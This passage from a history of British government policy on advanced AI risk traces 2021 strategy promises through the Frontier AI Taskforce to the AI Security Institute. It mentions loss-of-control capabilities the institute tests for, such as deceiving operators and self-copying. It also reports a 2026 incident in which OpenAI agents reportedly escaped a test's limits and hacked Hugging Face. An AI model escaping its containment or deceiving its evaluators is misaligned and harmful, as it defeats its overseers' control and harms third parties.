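The ministry's work with civilian officials is much better documented. On the day the defence strategy came out, CDEI published a blog post, *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), about the ethical principles it had developed with the ministry. The post is now listed under the centre's later name, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. So civilian and defence officials could work together on AI and say so in public. The principles did not need to be secret, but a study of how an AI system might escape control would be more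 sensitive, particularly if it drew on intelligence about foreign laboratories.

The remaining promise was to consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". Ministers could have discussed this at the National Security Council without public knowledge. The 2021 strategy gives only a weak hint about their priorities. In its closing pages, the government wrote that it and its new central science bodies would identify the technological capabilities Britain needed for the Prime Minister's "global science superpower ambitions". That brief was about getting more AI and did not require officials to look for evidence of danger, though they might have come across some.

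### Researchers outside government

Researchers concerned about existential risk had good access to government before the strategy came out. CLTR's founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, were former civil servants. In June 2021 the think tank published *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), a report on extreme risks with Toby Ord of Oxford as a lead author. Its biographical notes list the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science among the bodies that Ord had advised. Admirers of the report credit it with the section on AGI that appeared in the strategy three months later. The timing fits, and the report's influence would explain why a plan about growth and skills ended with a page on non-aligned AI. But influence on the commitment would not be evidence of work to fulfil it.

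Most of the documented contact after September 2021 went from researchers to the government. Five days after the strategy was published, eight researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk sent the Cabinet Office *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), in response to a call for evidence, open to anyone, on its planned resilience strategy. The centre's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* also argued that Britain was well placed to lead on extreme risks because it had "world class" experts, and named the centre itself and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked. This was partly self-promotion, but it was fair, because the government had promised to work with leading researchers and these were two of the obvious places to find them.

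The most direct evidence of contact with the Office for AI comes from CLTR's announcement that Jess Whittlestone was joining from Cambridge. CLTR wrote that she had given expert advice to several parts of government, including the Office for AI and CDEI, but gave no dates or topics. She had published widely on AI policy, so officials may have consulted her about ethics or regulation without raising AGI. According to the same announcement, the think tank had begun with two people and expected to have only six by the summer of 2022, covering biosecurity and risk management as well as AI.

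The 2022 entries in *Our Work* (2024), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), include the evidence on computing and three sets of policy proposals, on AI, biosecurity and risk management, all dated 22 September, just over two weeks after Liz Truss took office. The think tank responded to the regulation paper a few days later and sent evidence to two parliamentary committees before the end of the year. All of these entries are advice that CLTR offered, and none is described as work commissioned by a department.

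By 2024, CLTR reported that it had written a policy brief for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and commented on six draft assessments of chronic risks for the Cabinet Office. Showing drafts to outsiders requires much more trust than accepting their submissions. For 2022, by contrast, the Defence AI Strategy is the only known case in which these researchers saw drafts on AI. There may have been others, since the think tank says that much of its work consists of workshops and briefings, which might not appear in a list of publications.

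Prospect's interview *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks* (December 2022) reported that Dannreuther of CLTR and a colleague were working out what to contribute next to the resilience strategy. She described three kinds of AI risk, which were accidents, deliberate misuse, and systems that permanently lock in bad values. The discussion of accidents covered the difficulty of giving human values to machines that follow instructions literally, which is part of the alignment problem. The magazine expected the strategy in "the coming months", but the government published it, as the UK Government Resilience Framework, eleven days after the interview appeared. If CLTR had been closely involved in the final drafting, it would probably have known that publication was near, although it may have been planning a contribution for afterwards.

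Outsiders can check the think tank's influence on Parliament. CLTR told the Foreign Affairs Committee that updated foreign and security policy should keep focusing on extreme risks, and that senior officials should attend regular, externally run workshops on those risks. The committee cited this evidence in its December 2022 report. But a committee of MPs can only make recommendations, and the government was responsible for keeping the 2021 promises.

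The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation then based in Oxford, had its clearest documented contact with officials in this period through Anderljung's part in the work on the Defence AI Strategy. Its staff may have discussed other matters with civil servants, but there is no good public evidence that they contributed to any civilian assessment.

AI companies had more regular access, through advisory bodies. Ibrahim attended the AI Council's meetings in April and September 2022, while the members from Microsoft and Faculty sent apologies each time. Jack Clark, probably the co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, attended the CDEI board meeting at which Swanson presented the white paper. The officials responsible for the AGI promises were therefore in meetings with people from companies trying to build very capable general systems, and could have asked them how fast the technology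 was moving and what worried them. The published minutes suggest these meetings were mainly about regulation, funding and skills.

The AI Council took up general-purpose models in December 2022. Its draft memo, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), urged the government to build "national and sovereign capability" in large language models. The council argued that Britain would otherwise hand "the keys to a strategically significant technology" to overseas companies and become vulnerable in the public, private and security sectors. Cambridge researchers who contributed to the work say that a letter went that month to the science minister, George Freeman, who had by then returned to the post.

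The memo is the clearest sign from 2022 that advisers appointed by ministers saw such models as a national issue. But the danger it stresses is dependence on foreign suppliers. A minister who accepted the argument would have wanted Britain to build its own large models, which would do nothing to make them controllable and might bring more of the risk to Britain.

Almost all the evidence of researchers' contact with the government comes from the researchers. Their accounts are credible evidence that meetings took place, but weaker evidence that the meetings changed anything. The accounts are also less independent than the list of organisations suggests, because some of the apparent agreement between institutions comes from the same few people moving between them. Four of the seven people who assessed the Defence AI Strategy (Whittlestone, Cooke, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh) had also signed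 the Cambridge submission to the Cabinet Office nine months earlier.

### Little work, or hidden work?

Little was probably done on the promised assessment. The Office for AI was supposed to coordinate processes across government, so officials in several departments would have had to take part. When its staff reported to the AI Council on delivery of the strategy, the recorded discussion was about other things. The obvious outside contributors do not claim to have helped either. Whittlestone and colleagues promptly pointed out their influence on one line of a defence document, and they would have had as much reason to mention a role in a national assessment of AGI.

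Some informal work is still quite likely. Somebody in the Office for AI had been interested enough to put the section on AGI into the strategy, or at least to keep it there, and presumably remained interested after publication. An official may have read the research, talked to Whittlestone and written a note for a director. That would have been worth doing, but it falls well short of "cross-government processes". It would also fit with the Taskforce leaders' later statements that they found little expertise in advanced AI in government.

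The catastrophic-risk promise is harder to judge. The Ministry of Defence did some work with researchers, but whether the intelligence agencies did more is unknown. Studying AGI would have been prudent, but that doesn't establish that they did it. From February 2022 they also had to deal with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which would have left analysts less time for AGI.

A few documents could settle much of this, especially the work programme that the Office for AI was refining in September 2022 and any internal list tracking the strategy's actions. An entry for action 9 with a named official and milestones would show that the assessment had begun, while a blank entry would suggest that nobody had taken it on. The AI Council also agreed that September to write a note on delivering the strategy's next steps, which would show whether its members thought long-term risk was being neglected.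 The defence ministry's correspondence with the three research centres would show who approached whom and whether they discussed AI built outside the armed forces.

The classified National Security Risk Assessment of 2022 is the key document on the security side. The UK Government (2023) said in its list of reforms that officials were now to consider multiple scenarios for each risk and how risks depend on one another. If one of those scenarios was an AI system that nobody could control, then part of the government had assessed the danger before ChatGPT, regardless of what the Office for AI was doing. Papers on AI for the National Security Council could also help show whether this happened.

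Members of the public could now try to obtain the civilian papers through a freedom-of-information request to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which took over the Office for AI. They could ask for everything produced under action 9 between September 2021 and December 2022. If the department replied that it held no such information, that would be strong but not conclusive evidence that none was produced. GCHQ's papers cannot be obtained this way because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover it, and other departments can withhold material that relates to it.

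Parliamentary questions need to be equally specific. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government had assessed the national security risk from superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government on 7 November, said there was much uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". The government had said nearly the same thing in 2021. A question about what officials had produced by the end of 2022, and who had received it, would be harder to answer in general terms. Without a specific answer, historians may have to wait until the early 2040s, when departments are due to transfer their surviving records from 2022 to the National Archives.

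## From the March 2023 white paper to the Frontier AI Taskforce

The government addressed AGI again in March 2023, in its overdue white paper on AI regulation, which grew out of its 2022 work on the subject. Earlier that month it had announced a taskforce on large AI models, mainly to make Britain competitive. By November the taskforce had become an institute that tests advanced AI for dangers, including loss of human control. The taskforce was shaped more by Downing Street and people new to government than by the earlier regulation work, so its link to the promises of 2021 is harder to show.

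### AGI in the white paper

The reference to AGI is in a box about a proposed central risk function, a team in government that would look for AI risks affecting several sectors and decide which needed action. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote that this team would also monitor "high impact but low probability" risks. It gave two examples, "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and risks to biosecurity from AI.

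This was more explicit than the National AI Strategy and a change from July 2022, when ministers had steered regulators away from "hypothetical" risks. DSIT now accepted that an unlikely event could deserve attention because of how bad it would be. But it gave no figure or source for calling the probability low, and it added that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk".

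The risk team would keep a register of AI risks across the economy and society, and look for risks that no regulator covered. It could propose remedies for those gaps, such as changing a regulator's remit. DSIT wanted computer scientists on the team and hoped to learn from industries that record failures and near misses. A horizon-scanning function would follow trends in AI and bring researchers and companies together, though much of its brief was to make the most of new opportunities. The government would run both functions at first and might later hand them to an independent body.

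These plans built on the July 2022 line about horizon scanning. They were closer to the assessment promise than anything else the government had published since 2021, but as of March 2023 it had not yet carried them out.

DSIT said that it had "made an initial assessment of AI-specific risks", which sounds like the assessment promised in 2021, but it probably did not cover AGI. Its published examples were all harms that the AI of 2023 could already cause: deepfake pornography, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, biased decisions on loans, devices that listen in the home, disinformation and cyber-attacks. If officials had assessed AGI, Paul Scully would probably have mentioned it five weeks earlier, when he answered the written question about human-level systems.

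DSIT thought that specific regulation of foundation models would be "premature" because it might stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI. It also feared that putting too much responsibility on the models' developers would hold them back. Yet it acknowledged, as the July 2022 paper had not, that a defect in one foundation model could quickly affect every product built on it. DSIT responded to this risk by making large language models a "core focus" of its new monitoring, so its case for waiting depended on teams that did not yet exist.

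One idea for this monitoring was to track the computing power companies use to train their models, which is easier to measure than data or talent. The government might also require companies by law to report models above a certain size. DSIT also noted that developers were trying to build "alignment theory" into their models, and said it would need to work closely with researchers in the field.

Researchers worried about extreme risks were pleased. In a response published by CSER, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of them called the passage on AGI "encouraging" and looked forward to advising the government on the new functions. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) welcomed the recognition that foundation models might need different regulation from applications in particular sectors, but it also noted how much had happened in AI since March, including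 greater concern about risks to society as a whole.

### A taskforce to build and adopt AI

The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and security policy, and gave it £100 million on 24 April. According to the press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the money would pay for foundation model infrastructure and for AI in public services. The first pilots were due within six months.

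Ministers modelled the new body on the Covid vaccine taskforce. It would have an expert chair, combine government and industry expertise, and report directly to the Prime Minister and to Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. Its first aims were to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities in foundation models and to spread their use across the economy. The government hoped for faster diagnoses in hospitals and more free time for teachers, and cited research suggesting that widespread adoption could triple national productivity growth.

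From the start, Donelan said that the Taskforce would prioritise the safety and reliability of these systems, so that the public and businesses would trust them enough to adopt them. Encouraging adoption is a good reason to stop a chatbot from giving patients bad advice, but a weaker reason to study a system that might escape its developer's control, because such a system could be dangerous whether or not the public had adopted it. The press release does not mention AGI or catastrophic risk.

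The most likely precursor of this first version of the Taskforce is the AI Council's memo of December 2022, which called for "sovereign" capability in large language models. The shared word does not prove a link, because it is common in British policy. But the Council's job was to advise ministers, and four months later they funded something very like what it had asked for. The Taskforce therefore probably owed something to this 2022 work, though the work was about dependence on foreign suppliers.

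A parliamentary answer from the following month also suggests that ministers did not yet see the Taskforce as a response to extreme risk. A member of the House of Lords had asked about warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google to speak freely. Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister, replied on 22 May that he and Donelan had met Hinton that month. He listed the functions planned in the white paper, including horizon scanning and the risk register, but did not mention the Taskforce, although the government had given it £100 million four weeks earlier.

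### The turn to safety

Outside pressure had been building since March, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Ritchie and colleagues list Elon Musk among the signatories, along with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who in 2021 had asked the government to fund its promises on AI risk, and Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor. Damian Collins, who had been digital minister under Liz Truss, cited the letter in the Commons and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones called the white paper's approach "toothless exhortation".

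Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they talked politely about economic opportunities before Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks. He invited them to a summit on AI safety that Britain planned to hold in November. He also persuaded them to give the government access to new models before release, so that the Taskforce could test them for dangers.

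Other accounts give the visitors a larger part. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three men discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In an interview for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak remembered them saying that AI was accelerating, with profound effects on jobs and national security. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he said. The Taskforce already existed and had its money, so the newspaper oversimplifies when it traces the institute's origin to this meeting, but the Taskforce's main purpose may well have begun to change there.

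There is also a problem with the dates. TIME's sources said Sunak wanted to know why the company heads had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, about a job Sunak took after leaving office, gives the date of the meeting. The three men may have signed before the meeting and Downing Street may have known, or the sources may have conflated two events.

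It matters who raised the subject, because if Sunak came to the meeting ready to ask about the dangers of AI, somebody had probably briefed him, possibly an official who remembered the 2021 promises. But that isn't in any published account, and by late May he could have read about the dangers in a newspaper.

About three weeks later, Sunak told a technology conference that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety", and announced that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. That month he appointed Hogarth to chair the Taskforce. Hogarth had criticised the race towards AGI in print and written that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth linked the job to the coming safety summit. Sunak still spoke of growth and better public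 services, but he now also spoke of a duty to future generations to ensure AI developed safely.

The rest of the government took time to catch up. On 14 June Scully answered an MP's question about the risks of emerging AI. He cited the white paper's planned horizon scanning, much as he had in February, and mentioned neither the Taskforce nor the deal with the companies. Departments often reuse approved wording in such answers, but this one suggests that the Office for AI's work on regulation and Downing Street's work on safety were running separately.

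The deal was so vague that, according to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was still working out what "access" meant after Sunak had announced it. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy. The companies refused, since the weights were their most valuable property. Officials then realised they could do the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, and dropped the request. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests, because a company that could see the questions might adjust its model to pass. Testers would keep classified information out of the models, for instance by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

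If officials had spent 2022 studying how to assess advanced AI, they would probably have settled some of these questions already. The Office for AI could have asked DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim, at an AI Council meeting, what outsiders would need to test a model. Instead, Downing Street seems to have made a political promise first and worked out the technical details afterwards.

The Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. According to a written statement published by UK Parliament, the government chose the name to acknowledge the Taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes this as putting the Taskforce "on a permanent footing". Under its founding paper, however,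 the institute kept only the safety research and testing. The main aims in April, finding public-sector uses for AI and building up British capabilities, stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work.

Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, explained the urgency to MPs a week afterwards. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he said OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment, and said neither the government nor the developers could predict what those models would be able to do. He also said safety included whether a system's actions "align with the intentions of the user", which is close to the 2021 concern about non-aligned AI.

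By his dates, OpenAI was finishing GPT-4 at about the time the government published the AI Action Plan, which included nothing about monitoring progress in AI. Officials could hardly have known what an unreleased model would do, but the rise in spending on training was easier to follow, and a team watching it in 2022 might have given ministers some warning.

### What Hogarth found in government

In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and "just one frontier AI researcher". The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had interrupted a PhD to join in April. By Hogarth's measure, the department had no frontier AI researchers in March, when it published a white paper proposing a risk team with "deep technical understanding of AI".

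The figure helps check whether the government kept its assessment promise, which included evaluating its own technical expertise. An evaluation in 2022 would probably have found the same gap. Either nobody carried one out, or somebody did and ministers took at least a year to act on the result. The government had promised only to evaluate expertise, so it could have kept the promise without hiring anyone, but an assessment that left the responsible department without a single specialist would have been of little use.

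The count covers only one department, so it leaves out GCHQ, the defence laboratories and Downing Street's data science team, which helped the Taskforce with computing. It also excludes policy officials who understood the debate about AGI but hadn't trained a large model. Hogarth had a reason to stress the low starting point, since he went on to say that after only 11 weeks his researchers had over 50 years of combined experience, more than ten times the previous figure. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he left out the word "frontier" and wrote that DSIT had employed only one AI researcher of any kind, but his original version is more precise and easier to believe.

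The Taskforce then grew quickly. Hogarth (2023) reported that it had 150 years of experience and 11 partner organisations by the end of October, and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. In December 2023, DSIT's permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, told MPs that about 120 people worked in the department's dedicated AI teams, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

The advisory board was very close to what the catastrophic-risk promise had described. Its first members included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, as well as Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected scientists in AI, and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. The government assembled it in less than three months. ChatGPT and £100 million made it much easier to attract such people than it would have been in 2021, but ministers could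 probably have set up a smaller board in 2022 with researchers who were already offering their help.

Few of the people and organisations named in the first progress report had an obvious connection with the work of 2021 and 2022. Most of the partners were American, including ARC Evals, which tests models for catastrophic risks, and the security firm Trail of Bits. Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge joined the research effort, but CLTR, CSER and the Centre for the Governance of AI were not partners. Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director, came from Sunak's private office and had worked on Covid and Brexit. The UK government's biography of Nate Burnikell, the head of safety, lists earlier jobs on Covid and on housing Ukrainian refugees. Some officials from the Office for AI may have moved to the Taskforce, since both were part of DSIT.

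### Evidence that earlier work helped

The strongest evidence for continuity is the date of the white paper's line on AGI. DSIT published it eight weeks before Sunak met the company heads, and before either Rajkumar or Hogarth had arrived. White papers need approval from other departments, so officials had probably written the line before the open letter calling for a pause. Somebody in the department therefore already saw AGI as a matter for government. That person may have worked on the 2021 strategy, or may have come to this view a few months earlier because of ChatGPT.

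The government's work on horizon scanning and risk assessment can be traced past the white paper. In November 2023 the government described the Central AI Risk Function as "recently established", and in December Donelan told MPs that the team, whose work included horizon scanning, was already growing. This was about 15 months after the strategy's deadline for horizon scanning, but the plans of 2021 and 2022 can be traced to a working team. That team is separate from the Taskforce. The only link described in the founding paper is that the institute would supply the team with information.

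In the white paper, DSIT discussed tracking the computing power used for training and cited CLTR's evidence to the Future of Compute review, the study of computing capacity that the government had promised in 2021. A recommendation from researchers who worried about extreme risk had therefore reached the officials writing the policy.

The same area of policy also helped the Taskforce. In the March 2023 Budget, the government set aside around £900 million for a supercomputer and an AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers. The AI Safety Institute later received priority access to that resource, including the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol. Without powerful computers, its researchers would have had trouble running large tests or studying models in depth. The government had wanted the computers mainly for science and industry, so the benefit to safety was again a by-product.

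The 2021 section may also have helped by making AGI a respectable subject. An official who raised it with a sceptical minister in 2023 could point out that the government had already promised to take it seriously. This is plausible, but nobody involved appears to have said publicly that it happened.

### How participants and historians explain it

No official or minister publicly describing the Taskforce's origins appears to have credited the National AI Strategy. In the founding paper, the government dated the institute's origin to April 2023, and Donelan wrote in her foreword that ChatGPT was a "Sputnik moment" that had taken people by surprise. Hogarth wrote of a "standing start". In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did refer to reports that had "laid the groundwork" for international agreement on AI safety,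 but the one it cited came out in October 2023.

Several accounts give much of the credit to Rajkumar. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) quotes Clifford praising Rajkumar's part in the government's "enormous strides" on AI over the previous 18 months, or since about February 2023. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, a biography, calls him a co-founder of the institute and a co-creator of the summit. The UK government's *Henry De Zoete* says that de Zoete, who became Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023, led the setting up of both. The two claims are compatible, since Rajkumar worked for Donelan and de Zoete for Sunak. Neither biography traces the institute back to 2021.

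These people had little reason to credit the 2021 promises. Most of them arrived in 2023, and founders tend to remember the story as starting when they joined. Sunak would have gained nothing by sharing credit with Boris Johnson's government. The staff of the Office for AI, who could best say whether the promises mattered, have not published accounts. The lack of credit is therefore evidence against a strong link, but it does not rule out a weaker one.

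Some of the main participants also have ties to Anthropic, one of the three companies at the May meeting. Hogarth was an early investor but sold his stake after joining the government. Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic after leaving office, and Clifford took a job there in 2026. According to the official letter on Sunak's job, there is no suggestion that he took any decision in office in expectation of it. These ties are still relevant when judging accounts that put the company heads at the centre of events.

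In their 2025 history, Ritchie and colleagues attribute the change to ChatGPT, the open letters and Sunak's connections in Silicon Valley. They do not connect the 2021 strategy's section on catastrophic dangers with the Taskforce, but they find a precedent for the summit in 2018, when a House of Lords committee proposed a global meeting in London on the ethics of AI.

All three wrote the history for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and they end it by proposing a regulator for the most advanced AI. Markus Anderljung had helped to assess the Defence AI Strategy and was lead author on a 2023 paper about regulating "frontier" AI. According to the history, that term was becoming more widely used before the government adopted it for the Taskforce. The three therefore had some reason to emphasise the influence of early warnings from researchers, and their account is more convincing on this point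 because it gives the 2021 section so little weight.

There is good evidence that the white paper's risk team developed from earlier policy. The Taskforce's only clear links to earlier work are to the AI Council's campaign for British language models and the investment in computing. Its turn to safety can be explained without the 2021 commitment, because Sunak had heard the warnings, the companies were willing to cooperate, and a new body with funding and no established way of working was available to do the work.

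### The institute's remit and the two promises

The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, now does much of what the catastrophic-risk promise described. It tests whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. It also studies loss of control. The founding paper makes the 2021 worry about non-aligned systems testable by listing abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as a model's ability to deceive human operators, copy itself without help, and adapt to people's attempts to intervene.

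The institute is far larger than anything visible in 2022. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it had about 100 employees, some from the intelligence agencies, and £360 million of government funding. Its interim director at the time, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to test it, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

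The institute's work matches the assessment promise less fully, because the promise was to assess long-term safety and the institute mostly measures what existing models can do. The two overlap, since a model that tries to deceive its testers today is a warning about more capable ones. But tests cannot show how a future system will behave, or even that a current one is safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks". The promise also covered processes across government, which fall more to DSIT's risk team and its register.

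Prevention is a further gap. According to its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions. It relies on companies to cooperate, and The New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how those companies train their models. It can share a problem with a developer and advise ministers, but it cannot order anyone to stop. The government had promised in 2021 only to "understand" how to prevent catastrophic risks, so the institute arguably meets the wording, but whether that is enough depends on how ministers use what it learns.

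### What ministers said about AGI in 2025 and 2026

Ministers now give a standard answer to questions about AGI. On 17 December 2025 Baroness Lloyd gave the Lords the same answer as in November, that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously". Kanishka Narayan, then a junior DSIT minister, used almost the same words about AGI on 21 January 2026. Both said the institute's role was to build an evidence base on the risks, and that its work covers loss of control.

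The wording is slightly more cautious than in 2021. In the National AI Strategy, the government took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, while ministers now take seriously the possibility that somebody will develop AGI. The newer answers are nevertheless more informative, because ministers can cite an institution with staff and published research. Narayan also said that the government was preparing for "very rapid AI progress", which could transform society and national security. That is a more urgent concern than the strategy's "long term" risk. But he had been asked what steps the government was taking to develop safety mechanisms for AGI, and he named none beyond the institute's research and the general work of preparing.

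By September 2026 Narayan was Minister for AI and attended Cabinet. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee soon questioned him in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), about an incident in July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, asked whether companies had to report such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering new legal requirements.
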